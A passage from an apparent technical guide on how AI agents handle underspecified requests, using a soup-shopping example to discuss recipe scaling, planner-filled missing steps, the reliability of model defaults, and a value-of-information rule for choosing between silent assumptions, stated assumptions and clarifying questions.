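The amount of food needed scales with the number of people, but the water lost as steam at a gentle simmer depends mainly on the soup's surface area and the time on the stove. If a pot 20 cm across loses 0.3 litres in 25 minutes, a pot 28 cm across has about twice the surface area and loses about 0.6 litres. The smaller batch keeps 0.9 litres of its stock, so the larger one needs 2.5 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.85 litres, compared with 3 litres if all the stock were scaled by 2.5. The correction is small for this soup, but it grows with the simmering time and would matter for a sauce that cooks all afternoon.

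The lentils soften at the same rate however many there are, so the simmering time barely changes. Heating takes longer because the same burner has to warm two and a half times as much liquid. The two stages take 35 minutes in total for four people and 50 for ten. A plan that scaled both stages by two and a half would allow almost an hour and a half, which would turn the lentils to mush.

The right amount of salt is less clear. The larger soup needs roughly 2.5 times as much salt in total to taste the same, but the agent doesn't know how much is already in the stock. The plan should start with a low amount, because the cook can add more later but can't take it out. This uncertainty hardly affects the shopping list, since one packet covers either amount.

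Pot size also limits how much the user can cook at once. The ingredients for ten come to about 4.5 litres before any water boils off, so if the user's largest pot holds 4 litres, the plan needs a second pot.

### Missing steps from preconditions and effects

To work out a missing step, an agent needs to know each action's preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and its effects, which are true afterwards. Planning programs have represented actions this way for decades. Given the present state and a goal, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, with each action's preconditions true when that action begins.

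| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Simmer until soft | Ingredients in the pot, stove on | Vegetables soft, soup hot |
| Pour into the jug | Soup in the pot | Soup in the jug |
| Cool | Soup hot | Soup lukewarm |
| Blend | Vegetables soft, soup in the jug, soup no hotter than the jug allows | Soup smooth |
| Reheat | Soup in the pot, stove on | Soup hot |
| Serve | Soup smooth and hot | Soup in bowls |

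The steps missing from a recipe depend on the equipment. The card goes straight from simmering and seasoning to "blend, serve". If the blender's manual allows boiling liquid, the planner needs to add only the pouring. If the manual forbids hot liquid, the planner must add a cooling step before blending, then return the soup to the pot and reheat it, because serving requires "soup hot". A stick blender that works in the hot pot would make all these extra steps unnecessary.

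This method finds only the omissions that its definitions cover. Nothing in the table requires the lentils to be rinsed, so the planner will never add a rinsing step. Somebody has to add "lentils clean" as a precondition, or the agent has to compare the plan with published recipes.

### Robots that follow recipes

A robot can't perform a step that its plan leaves out, so robotics researchers have had to find ways to fill in missing steps. *Cook2LTL* (2023), by Mavrogiannis, Mavrogiannis and Aloimonos, uses a language model to do this. The system labels the parts of each instruction, such as the verb, the object and the time. If the robot has no built-in action for the verb, GPT-3.5 breaks it down into actions that the robot does have. The system then writes the plan in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. A plan for soup might begin *F*(fry ∧ *F*(add ∧ *F* simmer)),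 where *F* means "eventually". The system also saves each breakdown in a library so that it can reuse it without querying the model again.

In plans for 50 recipes, the robot could perform 94% of the actions. Saving the breakdowns cut requests to the model by 51% and running time by 59%. However, an action the robot can perform may still be wrong for the recipe. Mavrogiannis and colleagues also ran four simple tasks, such as chopping a tomato, in a simulated kitchen, in five sets of ten attempts. The system saved the first plan in each set and reused it, so success depended entirely on that plan. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with all ten attempts in a set succeeding or all ten failing.

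In *Real-World Cooking Robot System from Recipes Based on Food State Recognition*, Kanazawa, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the smaller task of translating the recipe into a sequence of ten cooking functions. A classical planner then filled in the steps between them, using the preconditions and effects of 17 actions. For a poached egg, the pot was empty, so the planner added steps for the robot to pick up a measuring cup, go to the tap, fetch water and pour it in. A two-armed robot cooked two recipes that were not among the system's examples, a fried egg with butter and a dish of boiled and sautéed broccoli, and the researchers who ate them found both tasty.

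The recipes were simplified versions, without steps such as cracking the egg, and people had programmed the robot's movements beforehand. The translation was also fragile. When Kanazawa and colleagues combined the broccoli recipe's numbered steps, GPT-4 left out putting the broccoli in the pot and changed "boil" to "cook", which in their system happens in a frying pan. A planner can't correct that kind of error, because it would find a consistent set of steps for the wrong cooking method.

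Cooking videos have missing steps too, because editors cut out dull moments such as fetching a knife. *Cooking Task Planning using LLM and Verified by Graph Network* (Takebayashi, Isume and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes a plan from a video's images and subtitles. A program then compares each action's preconditions with the current state of the kitchen. If the plan calls for the right hand to pick up a knife while that hand is full, for example, the program sends the mismatch back to the model, which revises the plan. The system produced plans that a robot could carry out for four of five recipes, compared with one of five for the language model alone. Five recipes is a very small test, and the researchers had first corrected some of the model's readings of the videos, but checking each step did catch errors that the model had missed.

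Later work has focused on defining more actions and on having models write the definitions. *RecipeMasterLLM* (2025) has a language model write robot instructions that list the abilities a task requires and which actions must come before others. *SIMMER* (2026) provides a simulated kitchen for testing models' plans, with 77 actions and 262 objects drawn from online cooking guides. Its "grab" action, for example, requires empty hands and an object that the agent can pick up. A planner with this many definitions could check far more of an ordinary recipe than one limited to the 17 actions in Kanazawa's kitchen.

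Breaking a recipe into small steps can also lose information. Lindes and Skiker asked ChatGPT to rewrite a scrambled egg recipe using a dozen simple commands. The original called for "a pinch of salt", but the rewritten version had the robot pick up the salt and put it down in the bowl, with no amount given. The original also offered a choice between slightly runny and fully cooked eggs, which became "Wait until eggs are cooked." An agent that rewrites an instruction should therefore check the new version against the old one and keep every amount and preference.

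### Knowing when to stop

"Until soft" gives the cook a goal but no way to check it. The agent should replace it with a test the cook can carry out. In the soup request, the user is the cook, so the plan could read: "Simmer until a lentil squashes flat under a spoon and a knife goes through the thickest piece of carrot without resistance." The test has two parts because the carrots may take longer than the lentils.

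A robot needs a test that suits its sensors. Kanazawa and colleagues trained a program to recognise from camera images when butter had melted, water had boiled and an egg had cooked, using only three recordings of each. On another recording, it was 3.8 seconds late for the butter, 1.1 seconds early for the water and 6.7 seconds early for the egg. Errors of a few seconds are harmless in a lentil soup, but conditions varied more when the robot actually cooked. It judged the butter melted too early and almost immediately judged the egg done, though the egg turned out properly cooked. They note that detecting softness would need a sense of touch, so a camera above the pot would be a poor way to check the lentils.

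Time is a useful fallback, but it doesn't show whether the lentils are soft. Lentils differ in variety and age, and stoves differ in heat, so 25 minutes may leave one batch hard and overcook another. A good plan uses time to schedule the checks, starting after 20 minutes, repeating every 5 minutes, and stopping to reconsider at 45. The upper limit matters because a program told to wait until something happens may wait forever. Old lentils, for example, sometimes never soften properly, and the cook then needs a different plan.

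Some stopping points are for the user to judge. An agent in a shopping app cannot measure when a dish has been seasoned "to taste", so the plan should give a starting amount and leave the tasting to the cook. Office tasks often have stopping points that an agent can check more easily. For example, "Work on the accounts until they balance" can end when the difference between two totals is zero.

Laboratory instructions need particular care. A protocol might read, "Add the acid slowly, then stir overnight at room temperature." "Slowly" often means that the reaction gives off heat, so the agent should specify a maximum temperature at which to pause the addition, which is more useful than a fixed number of drops per minute. That limit should come from the original publication or the laboratory's safety documents, not just a model's estimate of a typical value, because a value that is safe for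 most reactions could make this one boil over. "Overnight" often means "until the reaction has finished", which a chemist can check by testing a sample for leftover starting material.

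## Judging how far a model's default guesses can be trusted

When the text, the kitchen and the user's past orders don't show how to fill a gap, the agent has only the model's default guess. The model will nearly always produce one, good or bad, so it helps to know which kinds of guess tend to match what people want.

### What models get right without being told

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested this on prompts like those developers write for commercial products. The three tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they drew up 20 requirements a developer might have, such as warning travellers about bad weather. They took the candidates from published prompts, a model's brainstorming and mistakes in the output of smaller models. Human annotators then picked out the important ones.

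Each test prompt stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, rotated so that each requirement appeared in half of the task's prompts. Scripts and a language model then checked each output against all 20. A human reviewer agreed with about 96% of a sample of these checks.

The main experiment used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This near-perfect rate varied widely with the kind of requirement:

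| Requirement | Cases met almost perfectly when unstated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Came from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Came from brainstorming | 40.0% |
| Came from smaller models' mistakes | 21.5% |

Format conventions are much the same everywhere, and developers probably train models to follow them. An agent with the soup card will most likely put the ingredients before the steps without being told. A conditional requirement, such as "If a guest can't eat celery, buy a stock without it", is harder to guess because the model has to think of the condition first. The true difference may be larger than the table shows, because the checker passed a conditional requirement whenever it didn't apply. For example, advice about a trip within the user's own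 country automatically passed the requirement to mention visas.

The 41.1% depends on which requirements are on the list, so it is not a general success rate for defaults. About two-fifths of the requirements came from a search for things that smaller models got wrong, which makes the list harder than a random sample of users' wishes.

Newer models have since replaced all three. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson planning tasks and found the same pattern, although the models met only 25.1% of unstated requirements almost perfectly in those tasks. They also report that the results held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model too. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment on current models.

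Newer tests of related abilities suggest that the problem remains. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's files, records or test runs. In one task, payments at a user's shop are timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries them. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice.

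GPT-5.6-Sol met all five requirements in 64.1% of tasks when the instruction listed them, and in 10.9% when the instruction contained only what the user knew. The share of individual requirements it met fell less steeply, from 88.8% to 48.8%. The short instructions covered only about one requirement in seven, so the model supplied many of the others itself. But Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by twelve models, and in 25 the main fault was that the agent followed its own rule instead of one the project documented.

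In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests with unstated requirements, mostly phone tasks such as turning on Do Not Disturb for someone who still needs to receive emergency calls. The best model passed 48.3%. That figure is weak evidence of how models handle everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded every scenario that all the leading models passed.

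### Why stating everything doesn't solve the problem

If defaults are unreliable, a developer can state every requirement, but the model may then miss some of them. Yang and colleagues also tested this approach. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated only one. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%.

Some requirements interfered with each other. For example, asking for a code explanation that a beginner could follow made the models less likely to describe how the code handled errors. The models also failed to meet some requirements that had no obvious conflict with the others. GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3% when the prompt also contained the other requirements, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

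Extra detail can also mislead a model. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes programming problems in which a stated numerical limit triggered a memorised shortcut that didn't apply. When the researchers removed the limit, the model wrote a correct general solution.

Yang and colleagues had more success with choosing which requirements to state. Their program tried different subsets of the 19 requirements and measured how well the outputs met the full list. It raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. It was especially likely to drop format requirements, which the models tended to meet anyway. Similarly, the soup request would benefit more from a sentence about guests and allergies than from one asking for numbered steps.

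Current models may cope with longer lists, though 19 requirements is modest beside commercial prompts that run to thousands of words.

### Good sources for the wrong question

A developer can write code to check whether a response mentions visa requirements, but it is harder to tell when a long report has answered a different question from the one the user had in mind. Wen and colleagues studied this using their 176 pairs of researchers' first and last questions. Two team members independently labelled what the last version in each pair had added, then settled their differences. The additions they identified were scope, terminology and preferences.

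They then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing test collections. One original question concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery, and the version without scope left out the surgery. Three research agents answered both versions, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers on what the complete question had asked for. These are the results for ResearchQA, one of the collections, when the questions had lost all three kinds of information:

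| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, stripped question | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Scores fell by 26% to 53% on the second collection and by 40% to 45% on the third. Removing only the scope or only the technical terms usually caused a clear drop, while removing only the preferences caused a smaller one.

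Citation precision, which Wen and colleagues defined as the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany, hardly changed when the questions were fully stripped. It went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. But when the question about the bleeding drug no longer mentioned surgery, DR Tulu's answer was mainly about patients who were coughing up blood, and its score halved. Every citation in that answer could have been accurate even though the answer said little about tonsils. Similarly, a soup agent could take every amount from a respected cookbook and still buy food for the wrong number of people.

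The judge marked each answer against a question that the agent never saw, so the fall in scores needs careful interpretation. A general answer about bleeding is a fair response to a general question about bleeding. The fall measures how much less useful that answer is to a user who had something narrower in mind.

Wen and colleagues also looked for the source of the agents' guesses. They tried to trace each word of a search query to the user's question, earlier searches or retrieved documents. Words that came from none of these made up a larger share of the queries for stripped questions in most comparisons, which suggests that the agents relied more on expectations learned in training. Part of this increase would happen anyway, because a vaguer question has fewer useful words to borrow. Still, the fully stripped questions led all three agents to retrieve more new documents without adopting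 more of their terms, so the extra reading did little to replace the missing information.

### Why stated assumptions went with worse answers

For the last three columns of the table, Wen and colleagues sorted the runs by what the agents' reasoning and answers showed. An agent either asked the user, stated an assumption and continued, or was "unaware", meaning it showed no sign of noticing the gap, though it could have noticed without writing about it.

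Runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than unaware runs in three of the four conditions (scope removed, terms obscured, preferences removed, and all three combined), contrary to what one would expect. Taken at face value, this is an argument against having agents state their assumptions.

But the agents chose when to state an assumption, and probably did so mainly when the gap was obvious and hard to fill. Wen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. If a question about an eczema drug omits the words "moderate-to-severe", the agent can answer well without noticing the gap, because doctors usually prescribe the drug for eczema of that severity. DR Tulu got full marks on both versions of that question.

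An invented example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose an agent meets 100 easy gaps and 100 hard ones. Filling a gap silently lowers quality by 10 points if the gap is easy and 40 if it is hard, and stating the assumption always reduces that loss by 5 points. The agent states its assumption on 10 of the easy gaps and 60 of the hard ones. Quality then falls by an average of about 31 points when the agent states its assumption and about 19 when it doesn't, even though stating the assumption helped every time.

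A fair test would give the same agent the same question, with details removed, twice, once with an instruction to state its assumptions, and compare the answers. The test might still show that stating assumptions does some harm. When Wen and colleagues replaced the name of a species with "a fungus", DR Tulu's answer began to cover two kinds of fungal structure, as it had stated it would, and its score dropped from 0.75 to 0.25. An agent that names several readings may split its answer among them and address none of them well.

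The scoring also left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, because Wen and colleagues graded the first answer, before any user could correct it.

### Testing a default

The simplest way for a developer to check how stable a model's default is before relying on it is to run the same request many times and see whether the choice changes. If the soup agent plans for four people in eleven of twenty runs and for six people in the other nine, the number is close to arbitrary and the agent shouldn't treat it as knowledge.

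A few matching runs are only weak evidence that a model will keep making the same guess. If *n* independent runs all agree, the chance that the next one differs could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at 95% confidence. That is 26% after ten runs and 1% after about 300. Conditional requirements take even more runs to check if the developer tests on ordinary requests. Yang and colleagues calculate that if a requirement applies to a fifth of requests and the model breaks it half the time, a developer must read about 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure. It is quicker to write test requests in which the condition applies, such as a dinner with an allergic guest.

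The second check is to reword the request or change what surrounds it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the rate at which a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. Surrounding material can also override a default. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave four coding agents choices between two equally workable ways of writing something, such as writing an ID as a number or as text. In an almost empty project, all four agents had the same preferences. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed the code in 359 of 360 runs.

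The instructions in those runs told the agents to follow the project's conventions, so the result doesn't show that agents always follow existing material. Still, testing a model on a bare request may reveal little about its default in real use. A soup agent that plans for four when it has only the card might plan for two after reading a month of orders for a couple, even though the soup is for Saturday's dinner party.

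The third check is to change the model version. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, performance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One minor update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write skimmable product descriptions.

Defaults can also drift steadily over several versions. Amplifying, which sells such tests to toolmakers, gave five of Anthropic's Claude models the same programming requests for *What Fable Actually Chooses*. One request was to add a cache, which stores recent results so that a program need not fetch them again. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache and usually used an existing product such as Redis. The share of home-made caches rose to 27%, 33% and 46% in the next three models, then to 57% in Fable 5. The last figure is only 16 of 28 choices, and the company collected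 the runs months apart, so other changes may have contributed. Neither choice is wrong, but a user who expected Redis would get something else from the same request. All 16 of Fable 5's home-made caches came with a note naming Redis as the later replacement, which at least lets the user object.

Such changes can happen without the developer doing anything. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a provider may alter the safety filters or default settings around a model, or put a different model behind the same name, and that nothing in an old test result shows it is out of date. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates can make some answers worse even when the average score improves, and that no single measure, such as the model's confidence, reliably identifies those answers. A developer who depends on particular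 defaults therefore has to list them and retest each one after every change.

### Stable and still wrong

A default that passes all three checks is stable, but it may not be correct. The model might plan soup for four in every run only because many recipes serve four. The runs all draw on the same training, so their agreement adds no information about who is coming on Saturday.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often models consistently make the same wrong guess in programming. They had models write each program ten times from descriptions that other researchers had deliberately made unclear. GPT-4.1-mini's ten programs behaved identically and were all wrong for 23% of the ambiguous descriptions and 32% of the incomplete ones, compared with 11% of the originals. Some originals also had gaps. One asked for the maximum value in a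 list of mixed items, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. An agent that asks a question only when its own attempts disagree would not have asked which was meant.

Disagreement between answers is still a useful warning. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) put finance questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in several versions, such as paraphrased or with the options reordered. The original answer was wrong about 34% of the time when the answers varied a good deal, and about 6% of the time when they mostly agreed. But most answers fell in the second group, so it contained 60% of all the errors.

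Consulting a second model is of limited help, because the two models shared these consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using a small sample with known correct answers to measure how often the model's consistent answers are wrong. For the soup agent, the sample could be the user's last 20 dinners, with the number of people who came to each. If four was right for only nine of them, the agent should not order for four on Saturday without checking, even if every run gives that number.

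## Deciding whether to fill silently, state an assumption or ask

An agent that knows how reliable its guess is must still decide what to do with it. A guess that is right four times in five may be good enough for the amount of salt in a soup but not for the number of guests, because a mistake about the guests causes the user much more trouble. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have had a way to make this comparison, which they call the value of information.

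### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the amount by which learning an answer lowers the expected loss, which is the average loss over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities:

*value of information = expected loss of the best action now − expected loss if the agent learns the answer first*

The agent should ask when this value exceeds the cost of the question.

In the simplest case, the agent's guess is right with probability *p*, a right guess causes no loss and a wrong one causes a loss of *L*. Acting on the guess has an expected loss of (1−*p*)*L*. Learning the answer first would avoid that loss, so the value of information is also (1−*p*)*L*. If asking causes a loss of *c*, the agent should ask when (1−*p*)*L* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*. For example, if the loss is 2 for asking and 30 for an error, the agent should ask unless it is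 at least 93% sure. If the loss for an error is only 5, being 60% sure is enough to act without asking.

As with the amount of stock, acting on the most likely guess isn't always best. Suppose there is an 80% chance of four guests and a 20% chance of ten. Cooking for four when ten come causes a loss of 30, and cooking for ten when four come causes a loss of 6 in wasted food. The expected loss is 6.0 if the agent plans for four and 4.8 if it plans for ten, so an agent that can't ask should plan for ten. An answer would be worth 4.8 because it would eliminate that remaining expected loss.

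Asking a question doesn't help if the answer can't change what the agent does. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, show this with 43 planning tasks in which the agent's records lack some facts. In one task, the agent has to choose a blend of ingredients for candy, and some prices are out of date. The correct price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so there is no point in asking about it. The correct price of maltose does change the best blend. Similarly, if a user would buy carrots even at a higher price, the agent has no reason to ask about the increase.

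### Comparing all three options

The loss from stating an assumption depends on three more quantities: the chance *d* that the user catches an error in time, the loss *r* from repairing an error the user catches, and the loss *s* from reading the statement.

- Silent filling costs (1−*p*)*L*.
- A stated assumption costs (1−*p*)(1−*d*)*L* + (1−*p*)*dr* + *s*.
- Asking costs *c*.

In the second formula, the first term covers errors the user misses, and the second covers errors the user catches. The user spends time reading the assumption whether or not it is right.

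The table applies the formulas to three gaps in the soup request, with *c* = 2 and *s* = 0.5. One unit could be a minute of the user's time, or something the user would find equally annoying. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Gap | *p* | *L* | *d* | *r* | Silent | Stated | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 0.8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 | **1.00** | 1.02 | 2.00 |
| Lentil colour | 0.9 | 20 | 0.9 | 5 | 2.00 | **1.15** | 2.00 |
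| Number of guests | 0.8 | 30 | 0.6 | 5 | 6.00 | 3.50 | **2.00** |

The agent should choose the salt silently, state its assumption about the lentils and ask about the guests. Choosing the salt silently wins by only 0.02, far less than the likely error in the estimates, so stating that assumption would do equally well. The agent is equally sure about the salt and the guests, and it should treat them differently only because the stakes differ.

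If the only options for the lentils were to guess silently or ask, neither would be better than the other. Stating the assumption is better than both because the user will probably notice "red lentils" on the shopping list and can easily change it.

Stating an assumption is better than filling the gap silently when (1−*p*)*d*(*L*−*r*) > *s*. The statement is useless if nobody reads it (*d* = 0) or if repairing the error does as much harm as leaving it (*r* = *L*). For example, there is little benefit in an agent reporting how many people it catered for after the shop has delivered the food.

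If the other numbers for the guests stay the same, the agent should ask when *p* is below 0.90, state an assumption when it is between 0.90 and about 0.97, and fill silently above that. The choice also depends on *d*. If the user would catch more than 90% of errors about the guests, stating an assumption would be better than asking even at *p* = 0.8.

### An email assistant from 1999

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that made a similar choice. It read each email a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

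Horvitz gave each combination of action and user intention a utility, a number for how good the result would be. The expected utility of each action is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. The lines cross at two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

The thresholds could vary with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should need more confidence before opening one. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so the program should then need less confidence to act. Users could also set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

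When LookOut acted, it showed its guesses in an appointment form that the user could edit before saving. The form stated LookOut's assumptions and made them very easy to correct. If LookOut couldn't identify a day, it showed the whole week, because Horvitz preferred a program to do less and get it right. A soup agent could do the same by filling the basket with everything except the bread and leaving that choice to the user.

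LookOut's problem was simpler in one respect. It had to decide whether the user wanted a service at all, while in the soup case the user does want soup, and the agent has to choose among many possible values. The soup agent can also rarely do nothing, since an order needs a quantity.

### Estimating the chance that a guess is right

One way to estimate *p* is to have the model produce several interpretations and count how often each occurs. In *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023), the model writes a clarifying question and then answers it ten times as the user might. A second model groups answers with the same meaning, and each group's share of the ten is the estimated probability of that interpretation.

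In one of their examples, a system had to translate the sentence "There, on the trunk" into French. The model generated a question about which type of trunk the user meant. Six of the ten simulated answers described the back of a car and four described a storage box, so *p* for the more likely reading is 0.6.

Zhang and Choi measured the entropy of each set of answers, which is how evenly the answers are spread, and asked about the requests with the highest entropy. Entropy is useful for ranking requests, but it doesn't include the loss from a wrong guess. An even split between two brands of stock has more entropy than a 90% to 10% split on whether a guest eats meat, even though the second matters more.

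The method was tested on six combinations of model and task, and could ask about 10% of the inputs. Asking about a random 10% should gain, on average, 10% of the improvement from clarifying every input. The method gained between 6% and 24%, and beat random choice in five of the six combinations. Its scores for predicting which inputs would benefit from a question ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results are weak, but the models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, which are now very old.

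Ten samples are also too few when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. By the 95% limit used earlier for testing defaults, an agent would need about 90 identical samples to put *p* at about 0.97 and choose the number of guests silently. Even those samples would show only what the model tends to assume.

A model can also state how confident it is, but models tend to overstate their confidence. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Those predictions were about whole tasks, but an error of that size in an agent's confidence about one guess would change its choice. For the salt, a stated confidence of 0.77 gives an expected loss of 1.15 for silent filling. If the true probability were 0.22, that loss would be 3.90, and asking would have the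 lowest expected loss.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate. It concludes that the scores can rank cases but need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. To recalibrate a score of 90%, a developer can collect past guesses that the agent gave that score and replace it with the share that were right. Developers can also train the agent's confidence on whether its attempts succeeded, which made it a more reliable early signal in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026).

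### Letting a model apply the rule

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has language models do the whole calculation. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want and considers several questions, each with a limited set of answers. For each possible answer, it re-estimates the probabilities and works out how much better its final choice would be. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and acts when no question has a positive value after that subtraction.

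The tests included guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so there was more reason to ask questions about diseases. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition.

The two failures occurred when the penalty for asking questions was high. In the combined guessing games, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with the rule when the penalty was 0.05 per question, and the best alternative scored 3.65. When the penalty was 0.20, the rule scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. With accurate estimates, the rule should on average do no worse than never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

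In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues added the possibility that the user corrects the agent after it acts. Their agent, REVOIR, compares asking first with acting and being corrected. In question-answering tests with a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct its answers, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. The other methods asked more questions.

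In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked.

REVOIR considers only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. Its users were also simulated, and real users may not correct an agent so helpfully. When Tang and colleagues had 19 people respond to an agent's plans, 43% of the replies to a wrong plan rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact the agent needed. An ordinary simulated user withheld that fact only 7% of the time. A developer who estimates *r* from simulated users will tend to set it too low, because with real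 users the agent often has to ask a question after the correction.

### Losses and errors that nobody measures

An agent making soup can't look up how much getting the number of guests wrong would matter to this user, but a rough estimate can still separate the important gaps from the trivial ones. *LHAW* scores each piece of missing information as 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it is and for how easily an agent could guess it, then ranks the gaps by *criticality × (1 − guessability)*, which has the same form as (1−*p*)*L*.

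Tang and colleagues do not use the probability *p*. For each missing fact, they compare how each plan does if the fact is true and if it is false, choose the plan with the best worse case, and measure how much that plan could still lose. This method helps when the agent has no trustworthy estimate of *p*, but it treats a remote possibility the same as a likely one.

It is easy to overestimate how often users catch errors. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users judged agents' work on websites. They thought the job was done in 56% of 800 runs that had failed the task's automatic check, but in only 27% after seeing what had changed on the site. Some of these runs weren't real failures, because the user had asked the agent to stop before the final step. Even so, the drop suggests that an agent should show the result of its assumption along with the assumption. For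 example, "Soup for four: 250 g of lentils, £11.40 in total" gives the user more chances to notice a mistake than "I assumed four guests."

Users may also learn to ignore stated assumptions if most of them are harmless. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) reports a test of agents that turned engineers' briefs into design specifications. The notes included an assumption for five of the six wrong specifications, but also for 19 of the 41 right ones. A reader who checked every specification with such a note would find an error in about one in five. Long lists make this worse, since each statement takes time to read and makes the user less likely to notice the one that matters.

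Current models differ in whether they state their assumptions. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. Apart from some smaller versions, GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often left them unstated. If a travel plan doesn't say that it depends on driving, a user without a car might book a hotel before finding out. The models' general habits remained recognisable across different sets of tasks. The rule requires different behaviour for different gaps, so a fixed habit of stating or omitting assumptions will be wrong for some of them.

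### Looking, batching and waiting

Looking for the answer often carries a smaller penalty than asking for it. Suppose checking the calendar has a penalty of 0.1 and settles the number of guests 70% of the time. Looking first and asking only if that fails has an expected penalty of 0.1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.7, compared with 2 for asking straight away. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) built this order into their agent, which considers a question only after a tool has returned a result. They also used information gain as a training reward.

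*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search systematically made agents overconfident, so an agent should be careful not to raise *p* too far after a search.

Asking several questions in one message usually burdens the user less than asking them separately, because it interrupts them only once. If the first question carries a penalty of 2 and each further one adds 1, an agent that is already asking about the guests should ask about the lentil colour too, since 1 is less than the 1.15 for stating an assumption. Asking about the salt as well would be no better or worse than not asking. But the penalty for another question rises as the message gets longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow for this in their question-answering tests by applying no penalty to messages up to a certain length and an increasing penalty beyond it.

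The value of one answer can also depend on another. In a task about planning shared rides, Tang and colleagues calculated that not knowing when one vehicle had to return could make the plan 35% worse if the agent had only its original records, but less than 1% worse if it knew all the other missing facts. Not knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference when the agent had only those records, but could make the plan 14% worse once it knew the rest. For the soup, the size of the user's largest pot matters if ten people are coming but hardly matters if there are four. The agent can ask about the number of guests first, or ask about both in one message if a second interruption would bother the user more than an unnecessary question.

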